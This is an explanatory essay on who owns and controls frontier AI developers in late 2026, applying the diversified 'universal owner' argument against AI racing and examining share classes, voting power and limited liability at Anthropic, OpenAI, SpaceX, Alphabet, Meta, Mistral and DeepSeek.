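# Concentrated and Undiversified Ownership of Frontier AI Developers

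## The argument that diversified investors should oppose reckless AI development

The portfolio argument concerns investors who own a small piece of nearly every company. When one company takes a risk that could damage the whole economy, these investors receive only a small share of any gains, but they bear part of the damage through their shares in all the other companies. If the damage is likely enough and large enough, they have a financial reason to oppose the risk.

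Legal scholars developed the argument mainly for banks and oil companies. Investors and commentators have since applied it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The argument concerns only diversified investors, but these developers also have other owners, including founders, employees, venture funds, a nonprofit foundation, and the cloud and chip companies that supply them.

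### Shares, funds and racing

A share gives its owner an economic stake, meaning a claim on the company's profits and value, and usually a vote on matters such as who sits on the board. An owner's economic stake may be much larger or smaller than its voting power. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) treats control rights and economic rights as separate choices in the design of a young company, and describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both moved some control to outsiders with no financial interest in the business.

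An index fund buys the shares of every company in a stock market index, usually in proportion to their market value. Its manager cannot sell a company's shares over bad conduct while the company stays in the index. Savers receive the returns, but the manager usually casts the shareholder votes. A venture fund, by contrast, collects money from institutions and wealthy individuals and buys stakes in young companies whose shares do not yet trade on an exchange. Most of those stakes return little, and a few large successes provide most of the profit.

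A strategic investor is a company that buys shares in a developer it also does business with, for example by renting computing power to it. It may invest for reasons that have little to do with the return on the shares. Weiss mentions early access to the startup's technology and staff, and the growth of new markets for the investor's own products.

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less care, than a developer would without rivals. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks, has an entry for racing under "competitive dynamics". It describes developers or states that build and deploy AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces the entry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working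 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, presents an economic model of such a race. Its central trade-off, according to a summary by UChicago Harris, the school where two of the three work, is that whatever a company spends on moving faster it cannot spend on making its systems safer.

An externality, such as pollution, is a cost or benefit of a company's conduct that falls on others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) formally models an externality from AI. In the model, companies deploy AI agents that divert some of their capacity away from useful work. The total diversion across all companies affects the chance of a shared event that shrinks the output available to humans, so one company's agents can contribute to a loss for everyone. The model assumes the link between diversion and danger, with a parameter for its strength, so it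 illustrates the externality without measuring it.

### The four premises

The portfolio argument, applied to AI, has four premises:

1. Reckless AI development imposes expected losses on the rest of the economy.
2. Diversified investors own the developers.
3. Those investors have the power to influence the developers.
4. Across the whole portfolio, the losses outweigh the gains from racing.

The conclusion is that the investors' own interest opposes racing, and that they are in a position to do something about it.

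In premise 1, expected losses are losses weighted by their probability. A one percent chance of destroying a tenth of the value of all shares is an expected loss of 0.1 percent, or $100 billion if those shares are worth $100 trillion. An improbable accident can therefore add substantially to total expected losses.

A little algebra shows what premise 4 demands of different owners. Suppose an investor owns a fraction *s* of a developer and a fraction *m* of everything else. Racing adds an expected *G* to the developer's value, after counting any harm the developer would do to itself. It takes an expected *L* from everything else, after counting whatever other companies gain from having better AI sooner. The investor's wealth then changes by

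*sG* − *mL*,

and racing is a bad bargain for this investor whenever *L*/*G* is greater than *s*/*m*. An index fund that holds the same fraction of every company has *s* equal to *m*, and should object as soon as the losses elsewhere exceed the developer's gain. An investor whose fraction of the developer is ten times its fraction of everything else should object only when the losses exceed ten times the gain. For a founder with nearly all of their wealth in the developer, *m* is close to zero, and hardly any loss to other companies would be large enough to matter financially.

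Scholars have worked out this logic most fully for climate change, and invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose a pension fund owns 1 percent of every listed company, including an oil company that could add $10 billion to its value by opening new fields. The resulting emissions would cost the other companies $15 billion through flooded factories, failed harvests and higher insurance premiums. An investor whose only holding is 1 percent of the oil company would gain $100 million from the new fields. The pension fund would gain the same amount but lose $150 million on its other holdings. Selling its oil shares would not prevent that loss, and would pass its votes to someone with less reason to oppose the new fields.

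That last step explains why the literature turns so quickly from choosing investments to stewardship, the use of votes, meetings and public pressure to influence the companies one already owns. Karamally (2026), in a primer for the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, uses portfolio theory to make the point that spreading money over many companies protects an investor against trouble at any one of them, but not against a risk that affects the whole economy.

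### Where the argument comes from

The argument depends on a kind of owner that Hawley and Williams (1997) described in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*. Early in the twentieth century, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had identified the separation of ownership from control as the central problem of the American corporation. Hawley and Williams observed that ownership had been growing more concentrated again since the 1970s, this time in the hands of fiduciaries, institutions with a legal duty to the people whose money they manage. These were chiefly pension funds and mutual funds, and by the 1990s they owned more than half of the shares of the 1,000 largest US corporations. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), Hawley and Williams called such institutions "universal owners". A universal owner holds a cross-section of the economy, and its long-run return depends more on the economy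 as a whole than on any single company. Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, extended the term to some sovereign wealth funds, such as Norway's, whose interests also coincide "to a large degree" with those of the whole economy.

Universal Asset Owners' online guide, *Universal Owners*, lists Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American advocates of shareholder rights, alongside Hawley and Williams as the theory's intellectual roots. In *Two Challenges for Fiduciary Capitalism*, Monks (2007) wrote that the trustees who had become the majority owners of American business suffered from crippling conflicts of interest. The law required them to serve only the members of the pension plans. In practice, Monks thought, the financial conglomerates that did the work put pleasing current and future customers first, and no public authority enforced the duty.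 So one of the theory's founders already doubted whether universal owners would use the power that premise 3 ascribes to them.

The 2008 financial crisis gave John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon a reason to think that a universal owner might not be content for every company to maximize its own share price. Their lecture slides, *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities* (2012), set out three conditions under which maximizing a company's share price also serves society: share prices must be good predictors of the company's future cash flows, investors must be able to diversify away the risks of its projects, and law and regulation must make it pay for the social costs of what it does.

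A very large bank can violate these conditions because its failure would cause more harm than any court could make it pay for. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, by Armour and Gordon, adds that this harm also falls on the bank's own shareholders, most of whom hold many other companies. Those shareholders would want the bank to take less risk than a focus on raising its share price would encourage, so their interests diverge from the managers'. This makes premise 1 a concern for investors, since most owners of the dangerous company are also exposed to the harm it could cause.

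Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2019) extended the reasoning from banks to the whole market. Economists had already asked whether an investor with stakes in several competing companies, such as airlines, would prefer them to compete less. Condon considered an investor with stakes across the market, who should want to reduce any harm that one holding does to the others, even if that lowers the first company's profits. This contradicted the accepted views that diversified investors are "rationally reticent", with too little at stake in any company to bother monitoring it, and that all shareholders want the company to earn as much as possible. On Condon's account, minority shareholders who together hold a majority may have financial reasons to steer a company away from its most profitable course, and may act on them.

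Condon's evidence was the climate activism of large investors, which Condon says pressed fossil fuel producers into substantial emissions cuts. A case of diversified owners changing what a company does is the most useful kind of evidence for premise 3, but this evidence comes from companies with widely held, freely traded, voting shares.

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) offers a theory of which risks a fund manager should address. Systematic risk affects the whole market, so diversification cannot remove it. An index fund manager has little reason to second-guess the strategy of one company among thousands, but has good reason to support shareholder initiatives that lower systematic risk, because clients then earn a better return for the risk they bear. Gordon proposed climate change, financial instability and social instability as candidates, but not AI development. Gordon also insisted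 that such stewardship differs from "socially responsible investing", in which investors accept lower returns for the sake of a social good, because systematic stewardship requires no sacrifice across the portfolio as a whole.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that shareholders care about other people as well as money. Shareholders often cannot undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Only when they can does the usual argument hold, that a company should earn as much as possible and leave its shareholders to spend the proceeds on good causes. Zingales (2019) gave the example of Marathon Oil's flaring, the burning off of unwanted gas at a well. A shareholder who dislikes flaring has no cheap way to remove the smoke from the air. Hart and Zingales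 therefore proposed that companies follow their shareholders' preferences, as expressed in a vote.

Shareholder welfare, in this sense, covers more than the portfolio argument does. The sum *sG* − *mL* includes harm only when it reduces the value of something the investor owns, whereas a prosocial shareholder might also count harm to people who own no shares. The idea does not depend on diversification, since a founder with everything in one company may also prefer not to endanger the public. It can support caution where premise 4 fails, though it then relies on what owners happen to care about.

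Luca Enriques and Alessandro Romano would have corporate law keep most companies focused on maximizing their own value. They would enlist portfolio-minded shareholders only at the economy's most central companies, to prevent catastrophic externalities such as climate change or a financial crisis. If premise 1 is true, a frontier developer is a natural candidate to be one of these central companies.

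### The argument applied to AI

Alex Friedman, co-founder of the company Novata, applied the argument to AI most directly in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026), an essay written after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI. In the Irish Examiner version, Friedman argues that more risk can be rational for a single technology company if it brings a competitive advantage, and that speed at any cost can be rational for a state if it shifts the balance of power. But he says that sovereign wealth funds, public pension systems and large endowments own most of the world economy, so for them "a calamitous failure anywhere leads to loss everywhere". He concludes that their legal duty to seek long-term returns obliges them to treat existential risk as a binding category in their investment decisions.

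According to Friedman, these institutions hold more than $75 trillion in assets, equal to around 70 percent of world GDP. That percentage compares accumulated wealth with one year's output, so it indicates the institutions' size but doesn't show that they own most of the world's businesses.

Friedman proposes a "capital compact". A founding group of such institutions would invest only in companies, and hire only asset managers, that meet defined standards of AI oversight. Members would agree on a set of measurements and send the results to an independent nonprofit, which would publish anonymous benchmarks. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits. Friedman's precedents include the Sullivan Principles of 1977, through which investors pressed American companies over their conduct in apartheid South Africa. Friedman says the climate coalitions failed because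 their pledges seemed to come at the expense of returns. This is in some tension with Condon's account of investors successfully pressing oil companies.

In Friedman's version, these institutions exert influence by supplying or withholding money, and hardly at all by voting. This works only on developers that need money from them and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

Institutional investors have begun to make similar arguments, mostly more cautiously. Railpen, a British pension investor, says long-term investors must address AI's risks because AI could change whole economies over the long term. In *The next systemic risk?*, written for the consultancy LCP, Thakar advises pension clients to add AI to their risk registers and question their fund managers about it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on roundtables with 62 institutional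 investors from 12 countries and on 60 interviews. Most participants worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed shares.

Universal owners are strongest in listed shares, so the ownership of frontier developers bears first on premises 2 and 3. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models how AI affects share prices. In the model, ordinary households can buy listed AI shares, while "AI owners" also hold founders' stakes and pre-listing shares, which households cannot buy at any price. SpaceX listed only in June 2026 and Anthropic in November.

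An investor shut out in this way has a stronger motive to oppose racing, because *s* falls to zero in the formula, which removes the gain and leaves the loss *mL*. But the investor also has no votes, so any influence would have to come from elsewhere. Weiss notes that informal power over a young AI company tends to go to whoever controls the capital, computing power or knowledge it needs.

Shareholder votes also have limits. Weiss explains that, on the common reading of Delaware law, directors may consider the public interest only as a means to their own shareholders' long-term wealth. Public benefit corporations, which OpenAI and Anthropic both now are, require a broader balance. Most boards are not used to being asked to give up some of their company's value for the sake of shareholders' wider portfolios. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*,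 a 2024 research proposal, called investors' role in fuelling the race "unclear". That role depends on which investors hold the shares and what rights came with them.

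## Who owns and who votes at the frontier developers in late 2026

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, but neither has an ordinary vote. An entity organized by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes and no economic stake. Most frontier developers separate economic stakes from votes to some degree, though few companies do so as completely as Anthropic. Premise 2 of the portfolio argument, that diversified investors own the developers, concerns economic stakes, while premise 3, that those investors can influence the developers, depends largely on votes.

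| Developer | Holder | Economic stake | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | No ordinary votes |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | No ordinary votes |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, through their own shares | about 13%* | about 9–10%* |
| Anthropic | Founder LLC | None | 50.1% on most matters |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
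| Anthropic | Buyers in the public offering | about 8.5%* | about 6–7%* |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, about 21–24% after the February 2026 round* | Appoints the board |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 27% in October 2025, about 23–24% after the February 2026 round* | Appoints no directors |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | about 13% | Appoints no directors |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | about 42% before the February 2026 merger | about 79% before the merger |
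| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | roughly a tenth in 2025 | about 52% in 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 13% in 2025 | about 61% in 2025 |
| Mistral | ASML | about 11% in September 2025 | Not published |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | about 84% in 2024 | A majority |

Asterisks mark estimates, and the arithmetic is shown below. The Anthropic figures come from its 2026 listing documents and are the most reliable. The figures for the last five companies are older and more heavily rounded, and are a better guide to who has control than to the exact margin.

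### Anthropic's five classes of share

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first disclose who will control it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of common stock: A, E, F, N and T. Only Class A and Class N carry economic rights, and those rights are identical. Each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have no vote except where the law requires it. Delaware law, for example, generally lets the holders of a class vote on charter changes that would worsen that class's rights.

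Anthropic (2026) announced that the public had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Existing holders sold about 24 million of these, and the rest were new shares. Anthropic also sold 313 million Class N shares privately at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners.

Anthropic describes the Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon and Google are by far the largest. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists 1.94 billion shares for Amazon and 1.77 billion for Google, all Class N. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997.

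A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the stock market, the buyers would therefore get 1.94 billion votes that Amazon never had. Those votes would dilute only the other Class A holders, because Class A as a whole can never have more than 49.9 percent of the vote.

Classes F, T and E exist only for voting. Class F is a single share owned by the Founder LLC, whose only initial members are the seven co-founders. That share has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

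Class T is also a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and lets them elect a majority of the directors. Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes only on certain matters.

The Trust therefore elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Stockholders elect the other directors, which in practice means the Founder LLC does, because its 50.1 percent wins any ordinary vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as giving the founders still more power, because they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. If that is right, Class E matters more than its narrow voting rights might suggest.

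Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some governance requirements, including the rule that most directors be independent.

### How few people can direct the Founder LLC

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.8 percent of the shares outstanding. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that without extra votes, founders with stakes of this size would have had only a limited say once the company had public shareholders.

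Through the Founder LLC, a much smaller group can cast the deciding vote, because a majority of the co-founders controls how the Class F share is voted. When all seven take part in a yes-or-no decision, four are enough, and those four together own about 7 percent of Anthropic.

If a majority of the co-founders does not agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which leaves the decision to the Class A holders. A yes-or-no vote by all seven co-founders always produces a majority, so this fallback matters mainly when a co-founder abstains or has left.

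The Class F share lapses once the LLC has included fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could direct the controlling vote with less than 4 percent of the shares.

The gap between the co-founders' voting power and their wealth may widen further. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them with about 2.5 percent of the company between them. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder can give away 98 percent and still keep a say over the Class F share.

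The co-founders also vote their own Class A shares. About 13.2 billion shares of all classes were outstanding at the listing. Excluding the non-voting Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and the other buyers in the private sale, at most about 9.4 billion shares had votes. That number falls to about 8.5 billion if the 13.2 billion also includes the 847 million Class N shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund.

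The co-founders' 1.68 billion shares are 18 to 20 percent of Class A, which has 49.9 percent of the general vote. Those shares add 9 or 10 percentage points to the Founder LLC's 50.1 percent, giving the founders about 60 percent of the vote if they vote together. By the same method, all the buyers in the public offering together have 6 or 7 percent of the vote.

### Thirteen billion shares or eighteen billion

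*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion on the day Anthropic set the price. Dividing that by $83 gives about 18 billion shares, nearly 5 billion more than were outstanding. The larger number is fully diluted, meaning it also includes employees' options, restricted stock units (promises of shares that employees earn over time) and other securities that may later become shares.

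Anthropic's prospectus of November 10, which assumed a smaller offering, left the same ambiguity about the company's value. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* found that 13.09 billion shares were expected to be outstanding, worth between $916 billion and $1.02 trillion at the prices then offered. On a fully diluted basis, the top of that range was $1.4 trillion.

Most reports since the listing have used the larger share count. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion when the shares closed their first day at $97.17. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, gave a fully diluted value of $1.6 trillion at $88.91 a share. Both valuations imply about 18 billion shares.

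Based on shares outstanding, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. With this smaller share count, the price would have to reach $121 for the company to be worth $1.6 trillion. Two journalists using different share counts could therefore correctly report nearly the same value for Anthropic at share prices more than $30 apart.

Each holder's percentage also depends on which shares are counted. Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic's outstanding stock, Google 13.4 percent, and the co-founders a combined 13 percent. Fully diluted, those stakes fall to about 10.8, 9.8, and 9 percent. Outstanding shares are the right measure of who can vote now or would receive a dividend, but the diluted count is a better guide to who will eventually share in Anthropic's value.

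Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its holding to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 percent of Anthropic. Lichtenberg adds that the notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 percent, a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the listing. Amazon already appears to be over that limit, with 14.6 percent of the outstanding shares, so the remaining notes probably won't convert for some time. Conversion would give Amazon a larger claim on Anthropic's profits but no more power over its board, as long as the new shares were Class N like the rest.

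Venture funds have much smaller stakes than the two cloud companies. At the offering price, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock, according to Dina, and Bessemer Venture Partners held about $10 billion. Menlo and Lightspeed therefore each held a little over 2 percent of the outstanding shares, and Bessemer held just under 1 percent.

### OpenAI: a minority owner that appoints the board

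OpenAI's present ownership dates from its recapitalization in October 2025. Until then, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company whose investors held rights to a share of its profits, and many of those rights were capped. The recapitalization turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and replaced the profit rights with ordinary equity.

The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26 percent. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors had the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

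After the recapitalization, Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation did, but it had no say over who runs the company. The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. It also has a very large economic stake, though far less than a majority, whereas the bodies that choose Anthropic's board have none.

New investment has since reduced everyone's percentage. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, the value investors put on the company before adding their own cash. Amazon promised $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each.

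OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange and it publishes no regular share count, but the dilution can be calculated from its valuations before and after the round. OpenAI would be worth $840 billion after receiving all the money, so an owner who bought nothing in the round would keep 730/840, or 87 percent, of its former stake. Microsoft's stake would fall from 27 percent to 23.5 percent, and the foundation's from 26 percent to 22.6 percent.

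The dilution came in steps because the investors did not pay all at once. The Republic reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion first, and the other $35 billion only after OpenAI met certain conditions. Without that second payment, Microsoft would own about 24.5 percent of OpenAI and the foundation about 23.6 percent. OpenAI also expected more investors to join the round, which would dilute both stakes further.

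OpenAI values the foundation's stake at over $180 billion, which is at least 21.4 percent of $840 billion. That minimum is slightly below the share that simple dilution predicts, so the two are consistent. With these numbers, the stake can be estimated only to within roughly 21 to 24 percent.

SoftBank bought enough in the round to raise its stake, which EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026) puts at about 13 percent, based on the company's disclosures. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese summary of SoftBank's November results, reports that SoftBank's second Vision Fund paid the $30 billion in three equal parts, on the first of April, July and October, and that SoftBank sold bonds to fund the last part. The payments brought SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion.

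SoftBank's new shares account for about 3.6 percent of OpenAI at its $840 billion valuation, which implies that SoftBank owned nearly 11 percent before the round. At that valuation, Amazon's full $50 billion would buy about 6 percent and Nvidia's $30 billion about 3.6 percent. Amazon would then hold substantial stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic but would not appoint a director at either.

### Founders with extra votes: SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

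Anthropic's Class F share is a new way to keep control of a company. Founders have more often done this by holding shares with several votes each, commonly ten, while the public buys shares with one vote or none. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps records of American listings, found that 41 percent of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with an average of about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, the 2025 figure was 15 out of 31.

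Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years but have kept buying the shares, perhaps because refusing them would have meant missing many of the best-performing companies. According to Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg reports, technology companies that listed with unequal votes since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that unequal votes cause better returns, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand such votes.

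Musk controls SpaceX in this way, and with it xAI, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. Before the merger, he was usually reported to hold about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes. The merger changed both figures because Musk and xAI's other owners exchanged their holdings for SpaceX stock. The stock market listing in June then diluted all existing shareholders a little further.

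Oreskovic reports that the listing raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, so new investors bought only about 4 percent of SpaceX.

Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind and has been publicly listed since 2004, originally as Google. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares, which gave them about 52 percent of the votes in 2025, although they held only roughly a tenth of the economic value.

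Meta has the same ten-to-one arrangement. In 2025, Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes and about 13 percent of the company's value. Those figures may be out of date. According to a headline alongside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told its directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

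Outsiders already own a larger share of Alphabet and Meta than of the newer companies. People other than the controlling founders hold roughly nine-tenths of Alphabet's economic value and slightly less of Meta's, much of it through index funds and pension funds. Premise 2 has therefore been true of both since before either began training large language models.

### Mistral and DeepSeek

The pattern so far could be specific to the United States, where company law is unusually permissive about unequal voting rights. Mistral, the leading French developer, and DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, are a partial test of this explanation.

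ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, in a round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML received a stake of about 11 percent and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. Like Amazon and Nvidia, ASML is a company from elsewhere in the AI supply chain that holds a large minority stake in a developer without controlling it. Mistral has not published how votes are split among its founders and other investors, so it is evidence of the pattern only in economic ownership.

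DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84 percent of it in 2024 through other companies, so he didn't need special voting shares to control it. His voting power matched his economic stake, and almost no one else held a stake or votes.

DeepSeek's founder therefore controls the company, as in the American cases, but without separating voting power from investment. Developers separate the two when they need more money than their founders have. Training frontier models costs so much that the American companies sold most of their equity, and their founders, or the nonprofit at OpenAI, had to find another way to stay in control.

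### Where outside shareholders could win a vote

Ordinary investors can now buy shares in several developers that were closed to them a year earlier. Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX went public in June and Anthropic in November. Premise 2 is becoming true of more developers, though the offerings covered only about 4 percent of SpaceX and 8.5 percent of Anthropic.

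Premise 3 has lagged behind the others because outside shareholders lack control. Even if every outside shareholder of a developer, diversified or not, agreed that it was racing and should slow down, they would lose the vote at Meta with about 39 percent. At SpaceX, they would have had around 21 percent before the merger. At OpenAI, they could not appoint any directors.

At Anthropic, they would lose to the Founder LLC as long as most of the co-founders agreed. If the Class F share lapsed, the Class A holders would gain the power to elect only a minority of the board, because the Trust's right to elect the majority has no end date.

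Alphabet is the developer where other shareholders come closest to outvoting the founders. Page and Brin have a margin of about two points, and a Class B share generally loses nine of its ten votes when its owner sells it or gives it away. If the two founders sold or gave away a tenth of their Class B shares, the other shareholders would hold a majority of the votes.

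## Concentrated control and undiversified wealth are different things

Control and undiversified wealth have separate effects, even though the founders who control frontier developers usually have most of their wealth in those companies. An owner's other investments determine which risks it would profit from, and its votes determine whether it can make the developer take or avoid those risks.

| | Nearly all wealth in the developer | Wealth spread across the economy |
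|---|---|---|
| Controls the developer | A founder with most of the votes and no other large asset | A family office that kept its high-vote shares but has 99 percent of its wealth elsewhere |
| Does not control it | An employee whose savings are mostly company shares | An index fund |

Zuckerberg at Meta is close to the founder's position. Meta's employees may gain from the same risks in proportion to the shares they own, but have almost no say in whether the company takes those risks.

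No frontier developer is obviously controlled by a family office, a private firm that manages one rich family's money. Control normally requires a large stake, which leaves less money for other investments. Dhillon and Rossetto (2015) start from this trade-off between diversification and control in *Ownership Structure, Voting and Risk*. Shares with extra votes weaken the trade-off. When companies switch to unequal voting rights, their dominant shareholders can sell much of their stock, diversify and still keep control, according to *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking* by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka.

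Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not fit anywhere in the table. It has power over the board but no economic stake, so it has no financial reason to favor or oppose a risk.

### The decision rule

Suppose a developer is considering a risky step, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The step would add an expected $50 billion to the developer's value (*G*) and take an expected $200 billion from all other companies (*L*). As before, an owner gains if *sG*, its share of the developer's gain, is larger than *mL*, its share of the other companies' losses.

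A founder who owns 2 percent of the developer and almost nothing else gains $1 billion. A fund that owns 5 percent of the developer and 5 percent of everything else gains $2.5 billion on the developer and loses $10 billion elsewhere, a net loss of $7.5 billion. An investor breaks even when *s*/*m* equals *L*/*G*, which is 4 here. For example, an investor with 8 percent of the developer and 2 percent of everything else would gain $4 billion and lose $4 billion.

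Voting control does not affect this calculation, but it determines whether the developer takes the step. The developer takes it if the founder has most of the votes, even though it destroys $150 billion of value overall, and would not take it if the fund had those votes instead.

To get below a ratio of 4, an owner has to be much more diversified than the word usually suggests. Suppose the developer is worth $400 billion, so the founder's 2 percent is worth $8 billion, and all other companies together are worth $100 trillion. If the founder sells half of their stake and puts the money into an index fund, they own 1 percent of the developer and 0.004 percent of everything else, a ratio of 250. The step would still bring them $500 million and cost them $8 million. They would oppose it only if the developer made up less than about 1.6 percent of their wealth.

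The family office in the table is just below that limit. If it has $20 billion and holds 1 percent of that in the developer, it gains $25 million from the step and loses about $40 million. With 5 percent of its wealth in the developer, it would gain $125 million, lose $38 million, and vote for the step.

Giving shares away has a different effect from selling them. The gifts that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged will shrink *s* but leave *m* unchanged. A donor with few other assets would still gain from a risky step, but less.

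### How limited liability protects shareholders from the developer's losses

The $50 billion in the example already includes the developer's own losses, which limited liability caps. People harmed by a company can collect from the company but not from its shareholders, who can lose no more than the value of their shares.

The figures in the example follow if the step has a 90 percent chance of adding $100 billion to the developer's value and a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does $2.4 trillion of damage to other companies. The accident bankrupts the developer. Even if the victims receive its full value of $400 billion, $2 trillion of damage remains unpaid. The shareholders' expected gain is $90 billion minus $40 billion, or $50 billion, and the expected unpaid damage is $200 billion. If the accident did $10 trillion of damage instead, the shareholders would still expect to gain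 $50 billion.

If shareholders had to pay for all the damage in proportion to their stakes, they would expect to lose $150 billion ($90 billion minus $240 billion), and the founder's share of that loss would be $3 billion. Every shareholder would then have a reason to oppose the step, however diversified they were. The portfolio argument is needed only because the law leaves other people to bear much of the damage.

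Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argued that shareholders should be liable beyond their investment for a company's torts, which are wrongs for which victims can sue without having had a contract with the company. Collecting from every shareholder could take thousands of lawsuits, so LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would make the people who control the company liable instead. That would deter a controlling owner with a fortune elsewhere. It would do little more to deter a founder whose only large asset is shares in the developer, because if the developer went bankrupt, there would be almost nothing left to collect.

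Limited liability can also make a larger gamble more attractive than a small one. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic 2018) gives the example of an investment with a 90 percent chance of earning $100 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $900 million, which is worth nothing on average. If both outcomes are five times as large, the average for society is still zero. But investors who have put only $100 million into the company can lose no more than that, and other people bear the rest of the loss. The investors now have a 90 percent chance of earning $500 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million, which is worth $440 million to them on average.

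Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* applies the point to an AI developer with assets of less than $1 trillion. The developer can release a model in a way that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under that rule, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt it. A negligence rule restores some of the incentive, because a developer that took reasonable precautions might owe nothing.

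In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. This would make companies with the expertise to watch each other liable for part of the unpaid damage. Together they could pay more than a single developer could, but the amount would still be limited.

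### Owners with everything to lose

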